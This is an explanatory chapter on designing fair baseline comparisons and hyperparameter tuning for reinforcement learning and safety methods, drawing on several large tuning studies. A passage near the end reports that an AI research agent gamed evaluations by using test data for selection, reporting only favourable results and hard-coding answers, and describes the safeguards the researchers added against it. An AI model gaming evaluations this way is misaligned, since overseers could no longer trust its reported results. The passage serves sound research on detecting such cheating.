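The right-hand end of an estimated curve often depends on very few trials. The median best score of ten trials is the score v that half of all ten-trial searches would fail to beat. If V is the score of a single trial, then P(V ≤ v)¹⁰ = 0.5, so P(V ≤ v) is about 0.93. In a sample of 25 trials, this corresponds to the second-highest score. For twenty-trial searches, the median best score corresponds to the highest score in the same sample, so one lucky configuration can raise that whole end of the curve.

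In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) demonstrated the problem using two text classifiers, a simple network and an LSTM, which reads words in order. They drew samples of 25 trials from about 150 for each classifier. In one sample the LSTM overtook the simple network at some budget, and in another it never did. The curves gave no sign that either result was unreliable.

They solve this by putting a confidence band around the curve. They find upper and lower limits for P(V ≤ v) at every score v, then raise both limits to the nth power to get limits for the best of n trials. The method assumes random search, so it doesn't apply when someone adjusts values by hand after seeing each result.

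Lourie and colleagues tentatively suggest calling the evidence for a difference strong if the two bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve, and weak if only one band excludes the other method's estimated curve. With 48 trials per model, they found strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor at every budget, so a few dozen trials can be enough when the gap is large.

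### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same methods agree. For every pair of methods, check whether both rankings put them in the same order. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Four methods form six pairs. Suppose they rank A, B, C, D with default configurations. These are the values of tau for some possible rankings after tuning:

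| Ranking after tuning | Pairs in the same order | Pairs reversed | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A, B, D, C | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C, A, B, D | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 | 6 | −1 |

The second and third rows have the same tau, although only the second changes the winner. Tau also doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between methods, so swapping two nearly equal methods counts as much as swapping two very different ones. With only four methods, a high value can easily arise by chance. Four of the 24 possible orders have a tau of at least 0.67, so two unrelated rankings would agree that well one time in six.

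### Ten algorithms on 114 datasets

Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 agents with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, half from simulated robots and mazes and half from Atari games. Five of the algorithms ran on all the datasets, and the other five ran only on the robot and maze datasets. Most combinations of algorithm and dataset got about 200 trials, and the study took nearly a million GPU hours.

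After tuning, IQL overtook BCQ on both of the study's summary measures. The software changed along with the tuning, but that probably didn't raise scores by itself, since the original code for CQL, another of the ten algorithms, performed about as well as the tuned version.

Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, also ranked higher after tuning. It often comes near the bottom of published rankings, but once tuned it was near the middle on the robot and maze tasks. On Atari, a version that copies only the better episodes came first. However, the Atari data all came from well-trained agents, which makes copying unusually effective.

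Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of cases (83% without outliers), partly because the team searched such a wide range of settings. Learning rates varied by a factor of 1,000 for most algorithms, so many trials used values that no experienced researcher would choose.

To see how much tuning is enough, the team treated the full search's results as correct and checked how quickly smaller searches approached them. On the robot and maze tasks, most of the gain in score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. Researchers who stop tuning when scores level off could therefore publish the wrong ranking.

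The opposite happened on Atari, where the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials while scores kept rising. One likely reason is that only five algorithms were tested on Atari and BCQ was far behind the other four, so the order of four of the ten pairs was settled almost at once. The leading algorithms on the robot and maze tasks were much closer together. The full search is an imperfect reference, since 500 trials might have produced a different order.

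The choice of datasets can also change which method wins. The team drew thousands of random subsets of the 57 robot and maze datasets and compared the winner on each subset with the winner on all 57.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

The paper that introduced Decision Transformer, one of the ten algorithms, used 12 datasets for its robot tasks. Omi and colleagues searched their random subsets and found one with 10 datasets on which Decision Transformer comes clearly first, and one with 12 on which BCQ does. A researcher could get either result while tuning thoroughly and using an honest selection rule.

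Rankings also depended on who or what had produced the data. The team grouped the datasets by source, such as human operators, trained agents and scripted controllers. Tau between the groups' rankings averaged about 0.17, so about 41% of pairs changed order. Random groups of the same sizes averaged 0.26, or 37%, so much of the disagreement came from having few datasets in a group.

### Building better defaults

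To test whether the results of old searches can provide better defaults for new tasks, Omi and colleagues pooled the best 10% of trials from each environment. They used the median value of each numerical hyperparameter and the most common value of each hyperparameter with a fixed list of options. They then tested the resulting configurations on 25 environments that they had left out of the calculation.

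| Configuration | Average score | Average shortfall from the recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Library default | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Median of earlier good trials | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Tuned for each environment | 0.93 | 0.27 |

A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and a score of 1 matches the agent or person who produced the data. The average excludes the highest and lowest quarters of results. On both measures, the new defaults gave about half the benefit of full tuning without any trials in the new environment.

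The team also checked how often the default values fell in the range where good values for a new environment are concentrated. The new defaults did so 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 33% to 63% for the library defaults and 52% to 63% for values drawn at random from the search space. For at least one algorithm, then, the library defaults were less likely than random values to fall in that range.

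These defaults are a much better starting point for a baseline that nobody has the resources to tune, but they miss half the benefit of tuning, which can still decide a close comparison. The hyperparameters that matter most also change between environments, so no single set of values can suit them all. On the robot and maze tasks, the most influential hyperparameter was the discount factor for BCQ and the network width for Decision Transformer, so tuning only the learning rate would have missed both.

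### Why safety methods may behave differently

None of the ten algorithms has a cost bound, and Omi and colleagues measured only reward. A reward curve that levels off after 50 trials does not show whether the number of violations has levelled off.

When methods learn from stored data, every configuration trains on the same records, so a bad hyperparameter can't degrade the data. An agent that learns by acting collects its own data, so a configuration that makes it too cautious also leaves it with little experience to learn from. This could make online methods more sensitive to both configurations and seeds, and the figure of 25 to 50 trials may be too low for them.

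Another difference is that the team picked good configurations by running every trained agent for 100 episodes in the simulated environment. People often learn from stored data because trying out an agent is dangerous, and in that case they couldn't select configurations this way.

Tuning also changes the rankings of safety methods, as the tests of FOCOPS and of unlearning methods show. But nobody has run a search of this size on safety methods, so the percentages above are at best a rough guide for them.

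### Sensitivity to hyperparameters

Some methods need new values for every environment, while others do well everywhere with the same ones. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difference. They first rescale the scores in each environment so that 0 is the 5th percentile of all observed results and 1 is the 95th. An algorithm's sensitivity is then

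average score when tuned separately for each environment − best average score of any single configuration

Suppose the vase-avoiding robot works in a small room and a large one, and researchers try three configurations of each of two methods:

| Configuration | A, small room | A, large room | B, small room | B, large room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
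| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With separate tuning for each room, A averages 0.90 and B averages 0.85. With one configuration for both rooms, the third is best for each method, and B averages 0.80 to A's 0.70. A's sensitivity is 0.20 and B's is 0.05. A is the better choice for someone who can tune for every room, and B for someone who ships the same robot to every customer.

Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that rescale some of the numbers used in training. They tried 625 configurations of each in five simulated robot environments, with 200 seeds per configuration, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. None of the variants clearly both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity, although many people believe that such rescaling makes PPO easier to tune. The three variants that rescale the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action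 was than expected, raised both the tuned score and sensitivity.

For two of those three variants, sensitivity rose more than the tuned score. Sensitivity is defined above as the tuned average minus the score of the best single configuration, so these two must have scored lower than plain PPO when each method used its best single configuration throughout. They beat plain PPO when researchers tune for each environment, so a paper that reports only tuned scores would present them as improvements.

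The same study counts how many hyperparameters researchers have to tune for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. This count distinguishes methods with one sensitive hyperparameter from methods with several. It was higher for one of the advantage variants than for plain PPO, and which of the two scored better depended on how many hyperparameters the researchers tuned.

A method can have low sensitivity and still perform badly at its default setting. In the tests of PPO-Lagrangian, 0.1 was the best of the three clip values on all three tasks, so sensitivity to the clip value, measured on those results, would be zero. Yet the default of 0.3 reduced the method's reward on Point Push by more than two thirds. The measure compares tuning separately for each task with using the best shared configuration, and a library's default may be far from either.

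Adding easy environments in which every configuration does well also makes a method look less sensitive. Adkins and colleagues left out configurations whose training broke down in more than 10% of runs, and ignored the failed runs of the rest. That is reasonable for studying typical performance, but a safety researcher would want to know about those failures.

For a single hyperparameter, a plot of score against the hyperparameter's value is often enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that choosing a value will be easy if the curve is fairly flat over a wide range, but may be difficult if it has a narrow peak. The plot should cover enough values to include the peak, which the tests of PPO-Lagrangian's clip value may not have done.

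### Tuning seeds and test seeds

A configuration can also score best in a search because it suits the seeds used there. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) tuned agents on five seeds and then ran the chosen configurations on ten new ones. In one test, they tuned an agent called IDAAC on the game Bigfish using PB2, a search program that trains a group of agents side by side, replaces the worst with copies of the best, and changes the copies' hyperparameters during training.

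| Configuration of IDAAC on Bigfish | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| PB2, budget of 16 runs | 26.1 | 3.4 |
| PB2, budget of 64 runs | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Published values, tuned by hand | not reported | 6.8 |

The agent tuned with the smaller PB2 search performed almost four times as well as the agent using the published values on the tuning seeds, but only half as well on new seeds.

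Lucky seeds may not explain the whole drop. The search already used five seeds, and a configuration that does badly on most seeds would rarely do well on all five. PB2 also copies trained networks between agents, so the winning agent may have received a good network that a fresh run with the same hyperparameters would lack.

Random search doesn't copy networks, but it had similar trouble on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With 16 trials, it chose configurations that averaged 2,515 on the tuning seeds and 5,165 on new ones. With 64 trials, the average on the tuning seeds rose to 6,344, but the average on new seeds fell to 669. Results varied a lot between repeated searches. Overfitting wasn't universal. On Bigfish, for example, another search program called DEHB, with a budget of 16 runs, chose configurations that did better on the new seeds than on the tuning seeds.

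The remedy is to use separate seeds for tuning and testing. Researchers choose a configuration using the tuning seeds, then run it unchanged on the test seeds and report only those results. In the earlier example of fifty trials, luck alone could raise the top configuration's score by about 11 points. Averaging each configuration over five seeds would reduce that error to about 5 points, and reporting only the test results would remove the rest.

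Every method in a comparison should be tuned and scored in the same way. Eimer and colleagues warn against comparing a new method's score on its tuning seeds with a baseline's score on test seeds. They found that few papers report which seeds were used for tuning and which for testing, so readers usually can't rule out this mismatch. They recommend at least five tuning seeds, though in their own small tests, using more than three often worsened results on new seeds.

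Test seeds correct the reported score, but they can't improve a bad choice of configuration. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured how often a search picks a configuration that looks better in validation but does worse on new data. They reanalysed large collections of supervised learning searches. After they excluded searches with almost nothing to gain from tuning, about 60% showed no such loss. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first configuration tried. That rate ranged from almost zero to more than 15% across collections.

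### What tuning costs

Tuning takes data as well as computing time, and in reinforcement learning it can take a lot. Tang and Zhang, in *Ignoring Hyperparameter Tuning Costs Misleads the Development of Efficient RL Algorithms*, compare it with supervised learning, where every configuration can use the same examples, so the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of configurations. A reinforcement learning agent has to gather new experience for each configuration, so the data needed grows in proportion to the number of configurations. They prove that in the worst case no general-purpose search can avoid this.

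The researchers therefore propose multiplying the number of episodes a method needs by the number of configurations in its search. With three values per hyperparameter, plain PPO has 27 configurations. A version with a more refined way of estimating advantages has one more hyperparameter and thus 81 configurations, so it must learn more than three times as fast to rank higher. It beat plain PPO on episodes alone but lost once the researchers counted tuning. GRPO, a simpler related method with only nine configurations, still came last because it never reached the target score in two environments.

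The multiplication probably overstates the computation needed in practice. It counts every configuration in the grid, while many researchers would try only a sample. The proof also allows for configurations that start badly and finish best. Eimer and colleagues found that good configurations usually do better early in training, so a search can often drop the poor ones early. Doing so is riskier for long training runs, since several hyperparameter values that worked well for Atari agents in short runs were poor choices in runs a hundred times as long.

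For safety methods, failed tuning trials may themselves cause harm. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) points out that a tuning search relies on resetting the simulator for each configuration and discarding the bad results, which is impossible for an agent that learns in the real world. If a robot breaks 30 vases each time it learns to reach its charger, a search over 50 configurations in a real house would break 1,500, but a paper that counts only the chosen configuration's violations would report 30.

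Tuning the baseline as thoroughly as possible does not always make the comparison fair. If a new method is meant to learn safely in a real house on its first attempt, a baseline that needed 50 simulated attempts to find its settings isn't a realistic alternative. A fairer comparison would use the same baseline with settings chosen before it runs in the house.

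## How to design a fair comparison under new conditions

Whether a comparison is fair depends on what its readers want to know. A company that has a month to tune a robot in simulation may rightly prefer a different method than a hospital that has to switch its robot on tomorrow. A baseline configuration that is suitable for finding the hospital's best method can therefore lead the company to choose the wrong one.

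### Three questions

Most comparisons of safety methods under new conditions try to answer one of these questions:

1. Which method is best after someone tunes each one for the new setting?
2. Which method is best for a fixed tuning budget, such as ten trials or a week on one graphics processor?
3. Which method is best when nobody can retune it in the new setting?

Researchers deciding which idea to develop further usually need the first answer, which requires tuning every method close to its best performance. The "optimistic" tuning of older methods in the unlearning competition served this purpose. The second answer matters to users with little compute. If a method still falls short of its best performance after ten tuning trials, that shortfall is part of the result, because these users would experience it too. The third answer matters when failures in deployment would have serious consequences.

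A comparison at default settings can mislead researchers who want to know what a method can do, yet be the right test for someone who has to use those defaults. On Point Push, a better clip value more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward, so its default result is a poor measure of what the method can do. But FOCOPS would be the better choice for an engineer who had to install a controller with the library's values and could not try any others, because PPO-Lagrangian would earn only half as much reward with those values.

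Default settings are a fair baseline only if the user would really run them, and few careful developers would use untested library values in a hospital. They would tune in a simulator, freeze the configuration and then deploy it, so their fair baseline is the best configuration found in the simulator. The same restriction has to apply to the new method. If its inventors chose its values after seeing results in the new setting, while the baseline kept its old ones, the comparison can't be used to answer any of the three questions.

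### One configuration for many environments

A method that works everywhere with the same values is attractive to anyone who can't retune. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to test for this. (The published version, *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the benchmark a slightly different name.) It has four steps:

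1. Run every configuration in every environment with a few seeds.
2. Convert each score to the share of all results in that environment that it beats. A score of 0.25 means that it beats a quarter of them.
3. Pick the one configuration with the highest average across environments.
4. Run that configuration again in each environment with many more seeds, such as 100.

To check the benchmark, the team ran four algorithms 250 times with every configuration on six small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They treated the resulting rankings as correct, then simulated 10,000 papers, each using only a few of those runs. The table shows how often tuning separately for each task led to a wrong ranking of the four algorithms in the simulated papers.

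| Task | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 30 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With the new benchmark, three tuning seeds were enough to find the correct overall order in all 10,000 simulated papers. The whole procedure took 1,762 processor hours, compared with 2,208 for separate tuning with ten seeds. This comparison somewhat favors the benchmark, because it was judged on only one overall order and the chosen configurations were run with 250 seeds. Its conclusions about single tasks were less consistent.

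DeepQ, a variant of DQN, looked reliable when the team tuned it separately for each task, but in the benchmark its best single configuration did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

The benchmark's main limitation for new conditions is that it picks a configuration using the same tasks on which it reports results. Patterson and colleagues also tried picking a configuration on two randomly chosen tasks and testing it on all six. Even with 100 seeds per configuration, the ranking of the algorithms varied greatly depending on which two tasks they used. Testing on unfamiliar environments comes closer to answering the third question, but it requires a good number of tuning environments, because with only two, the ranking may mostly reflect which two the researchers chose.

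### Tuning on part of an agent's lifetime

Some agents keep learning after deployment, such as one that controls a water treatment plant. Their developers can test configurations for a while, but not for the years the agent will run. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) builds this limit into a test. Researchers may tune an agent only on runs that last k% of its lifetime. They then fix the hyperparameters and run the agent for the full lifetime.

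The team tested DQN on a game of catching falling objects, in which two parts of the agent's view swap places every 10,000 steps. They tuned the agent in runs of 100,000 steps, 1% of its 10-million-step lifetime. The tuned agent learned quickly, but then its performance collapsed. The same thing happened in a pole-balancing task that never changes, so a changing environment can't be the only cause.

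Short tuning runs favor settings that learn quickly. In the catching game, short runs led to a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the whole lifetime led to 0.0001. In the balancing task, short runs led to an agent that explored 1% of the time instead of 10%. Choosing the configuration whose worst seed did best gave somewhat more cautious values, but did not prevent the collapse.

In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk for the first half of its life and run for the second. The team tuned SAC, a standard method for controlling robots, on 1% of the lifetime. The tuned version did better at first than SAC with its published defaults, but it learned almost nothing after the switch to running, so the defaults again beat the result of a short search. However, these defaults had an advantage because they came from earlier work on the same family of simulated robots. In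 the two DQN tests, the comparison agent's values came from tuning over the whole lifetime, which no developer could do. The experiments are strong evidence against trusting short tuning runs, but weaker evidence for using library defaults.

Several techniques that help a network keep learning reduced the collapse, though none worked everywhere. Layer normalization worked well in the balancing task under every selection rule. In a larger grid world, where the rewards for some items changed every 150,000 steps, it did worse than most other techniques.

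### How a search space can decide the winner

Even a thorough search covers only the hyperparameters and ranges that someone chose to include. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed that different choices can lead to opposite conclusions. They repeated a well-known comparison of optimizers on an image classifier. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) beat Adam when they searched over learning rates and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, but the two performed about equally well once the search also included Adam's epsilon. As with the recommender baselines, statistical tests would not have caught the problem.

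The team's definition of a trustworthy procedure covers this case. Let p be a claim such as "SGD beats Adam". A procedure is safe for a time budget t if

not (someone could use it to support p within time t, and someone could use it to support not-p within time t)

They also proposed a defence for random search. Researchers run K × R trials, split them into R groups of K, and draw a conclusion only if every group supports it. The defence works if

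R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

Here γ limits how much two acceptable searches may differ, so that no configuration is more than e^γ times as likely under one as under the other. Suppose K is 10 and a rival has time for 1,000 trials. If γ is 0.1, so that likelihoods differ by at most 11%, the defence needs 17 groups, or 170 trials. If γ is 1, it needs 1,485 groups, or 14,850 trials. The defence is therefore practical only when the searches closely resemble one another. It doesn't cover the dispute over epsilon, because no value of γ limits the difference between a search that fixes epsilon and one that tries very different values.

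Cooper and colleagues therefore first looked for a sensible range for epsilon, then ran 200 trials per optimizer with a looser version of the rule. About 79% of their random subsamples contradicted the claim that SGD beats Adam. That was enough to reject the claim if they required 75% agreement, but not 80%.

The final search range for epsilon, 10¹⁰ to 10¹², is far above the usual default of 10⁻⁸. Adam divides each update by a running measure of gradient size plus epsilon. When epsilon is that large, the divisor hardly varies, and Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum. Someone could reasonably object that the second search in effect found SGD. The first search measures how well Adam performs as people normally use it, while the second measures the best Adam's formula can do. If a paper reports only "tuned Adam", readers can't tell which of these it measured.

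### A procedure

These steps reduce the room for such problems.

1. Write down the question, the setting and the claim before the first run. "Safer in museums after tuning" and "safer in museums without retuning" need different experiments.
2. List each method's search space and who chose it. Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, guidelines from the COSEAL network of researchers who study how to choose and configure algorithms, say that the space should include existing defaults and be broad enough to contain the best values. If a method's best value lies at the edge of its range, widen the range.
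3. Fix the tuning budget and one selection rule, covering harm as well as performance, for all the methods.
4. Tune on environments and seeds that the final test does not use. For the first two questions, the tuning and test environments should both come from the new setting. For the third, the tuning environments should come only from the old setting or from a simulator that users would have.
5. Run each method's old default in the same test and report it beside the tuned result. This shows how much the default costs, and it helps readers who can't retune.
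6. Extend the search, for example to twice as many trials, and check whether the ranking stays the same. If it changes, report that the order is unsettled. Choosing the budget that gives the preferred winner would defeat the purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has used simulated living rooms to develop a filter that blocks a robot's risky moves. They now want to know whether it is better than PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS in museums, where the vases stand closer together. They will count successful trips per 100 and allow a robot to break at most 10 vases per 100 trips.

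| Method | Hyperparameters in the search | Who chose the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Learning rate, clip value, entropy coefficient, blocking threshold, filter's learning rate | The team |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learning rate, clip value, entropy coefficient, multiplier's learning rate | The team, after advice from an experienced user |
| FOCOPS | Learning rate, entropy coefficient, weight on the KL penalty, multiplier's learning rate | The team, after advice from an experienced user |

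The comparison starts with 50 tuning trials per method, because most of the gain in the largest tuning study came within the first 25 to 50 trials. It then extends the search to 100. The first trial always uses the old default, and each trial covers four floor plans with three seeds. Among the configurations that meet the limit on vases, the one with the most successful trips is selected. The final test uses eight other floor plans and ten new seeds.

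| Stage | Calculation | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 trials | 3 methods × 50 configurations × 4 plans × 3 seeds | 1,800 |
| Next 50 trials | 3 methods × 50 configurations × 4 plans × 3 seeds | 1,800 |
| Final test | 3 methods × 3 configurations × 8 plans × 10 seeds | 720 |
| Total | | 4,320 |

The three configurations in the final test are the old default, the best of 50 and the best of 100. Suppose that all of them meet the limit on vases and that these are the average numbers of successful trips:

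| Method | Old default | Best of 50 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 74 | 81 | 82 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 52 | 84 | 86 |
| FOCOPS | 62 | 77 | 78 |

If the team had tuned only the filter, they would have reported 81 trips against 62 for the better baseline, a lead of 19. After equal tuning, PPO-Lagrangian is ahead by 3 trips, and by 4 with the larger budget. The order is the same with both budgets, but the lead may be due to chance. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 15 trips, the difference between two averages of 80 runs has a standard error of about 2.4. The team should report that the two methods perform about equally well after tuning.

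If all three defaults come from living rooms, the first column can be used to answer the third question. In that column, the filter leads by 12 trips, or five standard errors. The team can therefore claim an advantage for users who can't retune, which may be the more useful finding for a safety method.

The search records also help answer the second question. For a user who can run only five trials, the team can use the 100 recorded trials to calculate the best score each method would be expected to reach in five. Those scores come from the tuning floor plans, so they will be slightly too high.

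### Choices with good arguments on both sides

Equal budgets can mean equal numbers of trials or equal compute. If one method trains in an hour and another in ten, a budget of 100 hours each allows 100 trials of the first and 10 of the second. If both draw their scores from the bell curve used earlier, the expected best scores are 62.5 and 57.7, although neither method is better. Giving each method the same number of trials removes this gap, but it gives the slow method ten times the compute, which a user with a fixed budget doesn't have. Equal compute therefore suits the second question, and equal trials usually suit the first. If more trials would no longer raise either method's best score, the choice hardly matters.

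A fixed number of trials covers less of the search space for methods with more hyperparameters. With three values for each, five hyperparameters give 243 combinations and seven give 2,187, so fifty trials cover about a fifth of the smaller grid and 2% of the larger one. The inventor of the more complicated method may therefore ask for extra trials. The counterargument is that users will have to search the larger space too. Patterson and colleagues also warn that tuning with few seeds makes published results too optimistic, especially for algorithms with more hyperparameters, though separate test seeds correct for this. A reasonable compromise is to give every method the same number of trials and let its inventors fix some hyperparameters at their old values, so that the trials are spent on the rest.

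Advice from a baseline's developers can make up for the new team's inexperience with it. But the developers have a stake in the result, and their advice draws on many earlier trials that nobody has counted. If only one baseline's developers reply, that baseline gains an advantage. The new team can keep most of the benefit by asking every baseline's developers for ranges of settings before any results exist, and publishing the replies. Ranges are also safer than a single configuration, which might suit only the conditions the baseline was developed for.

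A baseline's published score is more useful for checking that the baseline's code works than for copying into a new comparison. Copying the score saves compute and uses its authors' own best effort, but a new setting usually has no score to copy. Even in an old setting, copied scores can mislead, as they did in adversarial training. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, used published scores as a check when they tested AI research agents on 20 scientific benchmarks. They accepted a benchmark only if their own rerun of its baseline came close to the published figure. Running the released code was rarely enough, and for three benchmarks they had to add a missing training pipeline. Matching the old score shows that the code is right, and tuning for the new setting can then begin.

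### Can researchers afford it?

For simulated robots, the simulator's speed largely determines whether thousands of training runs are practical. Suppose each of the 4,320 runs in the example lasts 300 million steps. They would take about 24 days on one graphics processor at the speed Tomilin and colleagues measured for PPO on their own benchmark, but about two years at the top speed they measured on Safety-Gymnasium.

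A smaller version is still worth doing. Ten trials per method, followed by a test of the default and tuned configurations, would take 840 runs, less than a fifth of the total. This version would omit the larger-budget check, so the team would have to be more cautious about close results.

Surrogate benchmarks can further reduce the compute a comparison needs. Their designers run many configurations once and fit a model that predicts the score of any other configuration in a fraction of a second. Eimer and colleagues recommend them, particularly for groups with little compute, but warn that rankings can differ from those in real experiments and suggest confirming the main results with real runs. Surrogates are less useful under new conditions, because someone has to collect results in the new setting before the model can predict scores there.

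AI agents can do much of the human work. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (2026) presents a model for controlling robots. An automated system proposed configurations, tested them in runs of 1,000 steps, and then trained the chosen one for longer. The final model did best after 30,000 steps, 30 times the length of the trials. The collapse that Mesbahi and colleagues found is a reason to be careful with such short trials, although this model learned from recorded demonstrations and may not have the same problem.

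Agents may not tune enough unless told to. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) tested AIDE, an agent that writes and improves machine learning programs, on nine competitions. Adding explicit tuning guidance raised its scores on seven of them, mostly where its earlier results left plenty of room for improvement. An agent that receives detailed instructions for the new method and a brief request to "run the baseline" may therefore repeat the familiar human bias of tuning the new method more than the baseline.

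Agents that tune methods may also cheat. When Zhong and colleagues first gave an agent the original code and data of 12 scientific tasks, it gamed the evaluation on five. In some cases it used test data to choose models or hyperparameters, and in others it reported only favourable results or wrote the answers into the program. The team then blocked the agent's access to the test data, had a separate agent do the scoring, and had another inspect the records. These inspections found no cheating in the main experiments. Keeping tuning and test data apart matters even more when an agent does the tuning, because it can try many shortcuts quickly.

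Agents could make comparisons fairer if researchers use the same agent to tune every method, with the same instructions and compute, and hide from it which method is new. The agent still wouldn't be equally familiar with every method, since its training data probably contains much more about PPO-Lagrangian than about a method invented last month.

### What counts as equal effort?

Agents can also change the methods themselves, which makes equal effort harder to define. In the main experiments by Zhong and colleagues, published in October 2026, each agent had 12 hours and eight graphics processors to improve a published model. Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, improved the results by 10.4% on average. On six of the benchmarks, the team gave it the same resources but let it tune only the hyperparameters already listed in the published model's configuration. The last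 column shows whether each model had been tuned for its original paper.

| Benchmark | Improvement from tuning alone | Improvement with any change allowed (average of four runs) | Already tuned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (changing objects in the sky) | 0.2% | 0.5% | Yes |
| DART-Eval (DNA) | 2.7% | 6.1% | No |
| TIDMAD (dark matter signals) | 3.5% | 7.5% | No |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 1.4% | 11.6% | Yes |
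| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 4.3% | 45.9% | Yes |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 4.6% | 47.9% | Yes |

Tuning alone recovered little of the larger gains, but its effect seems to depend on whether the model had already been tuned (see the last column). On the two benchmarks where nobody had tuned the model, tuning recovered nearly half of the agent's gain. On the three with large gains where the model was already tuned, it recovered about a tenth, probably because earlier researchers had already achieved most of the improvement that tuning could offer. Six benchmarks are too few to be sure, but untuned baselines may still matter, since the source papers of 10 of the study's 20 benchmarks had used fixed values without tuning.

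How to interpret the restricted test also depends on what its rules count as tuning. On Mars-Bench, much of the unrestricted gain came from replacing the object detection network. If a configuration includes the network's architecture, replacing it is a kind of tuning that the restricted agent was not allowed to do. On PFDelta, the agent added the quantity used for scoring to the training objective, which is closer to inventing a new method.

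Equal tuning effort requires giving the agent the same freedom to change each method, as well as the same compute. If an agent may redesign the new method's network but may only adjust the baseline's learning rate, the baseline is at a disadvantage even with the same number of trials. If the agent may change anything, it could turn both methods into the same program, and the comparison would no longer test the original ideas. Researchers testing a new safety objective could let the agent change every method's network and training settings but not its objective. A company choosing a robot controller has no reason to impose that limit, because it only needs the best controller that the available effort can produce.

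The instructions given to an agent also count as tuning effort. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus short guides on finding research ideas, managing experiments and checking its own progress, its average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% with the same time and hardware. Two teams could therefore both report "12 hours of agent tuning" even though one gave its agent much more help. A paper should publish the instructions the agent received for every method.

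### What reporting guidelines ask for

To prevent unfair baselines, the COSEAL guidelines recommend giving all methods identical tuning budgets, treating baselines with the same care as the new method, and standardizing the other tuning decisions unless there is a good reason not to. The aim is to get the best possible performance from every method, which fits the first question. The guidelines also note that tuning across several tasks and testing on a held-out task gives different information from tuning for each task. This is close to the difference between the third question and the first.

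*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist agreed on by 19 researchers from several fields, and it focuses on what a paper has to disclose. Its 32 items include how the researchers selected their models, how they tuned the hyperparameters, and why their baselines are appropriate. Other items cover leaks of test data into training and the contexts in which the findings may not hold.

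A paper could fill in the REFORMS item on tuning by stating that its baselines ran with library defaults. It would still have to justify those baselines, but the checklist doesn't require equal budgets. The COSEAL guidelines do, but they have no short form for reviewers to ask authors to complete. The two would work well together if researchers followed COSEAL in the experiment and used a checklist like REFORMS to record what they did.

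Neither document is meant for papers that propose safety methods. COSEAL wrote for people who study algorithm configuration and selection, and REFORMS is for scientists who use machine learning to support claims about the world. Kapoor and colleagues place research on new machine learning methods outside the scope of REFORMS, although they say parts of it could help there. A version for safety research would need to add the three questions, the cost bound or other limit on harm, and the number of configurations tried for each baseline.

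Checklists can change what researchers publish. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included code and data in 2018. The next year the conference introduced a checklist that recommended but did not require including them, and the share rose to over 75%. Other changes may have contributed to the rise. Reporting how many configurations were tried for each baseline would take far less work than preparing code for release.
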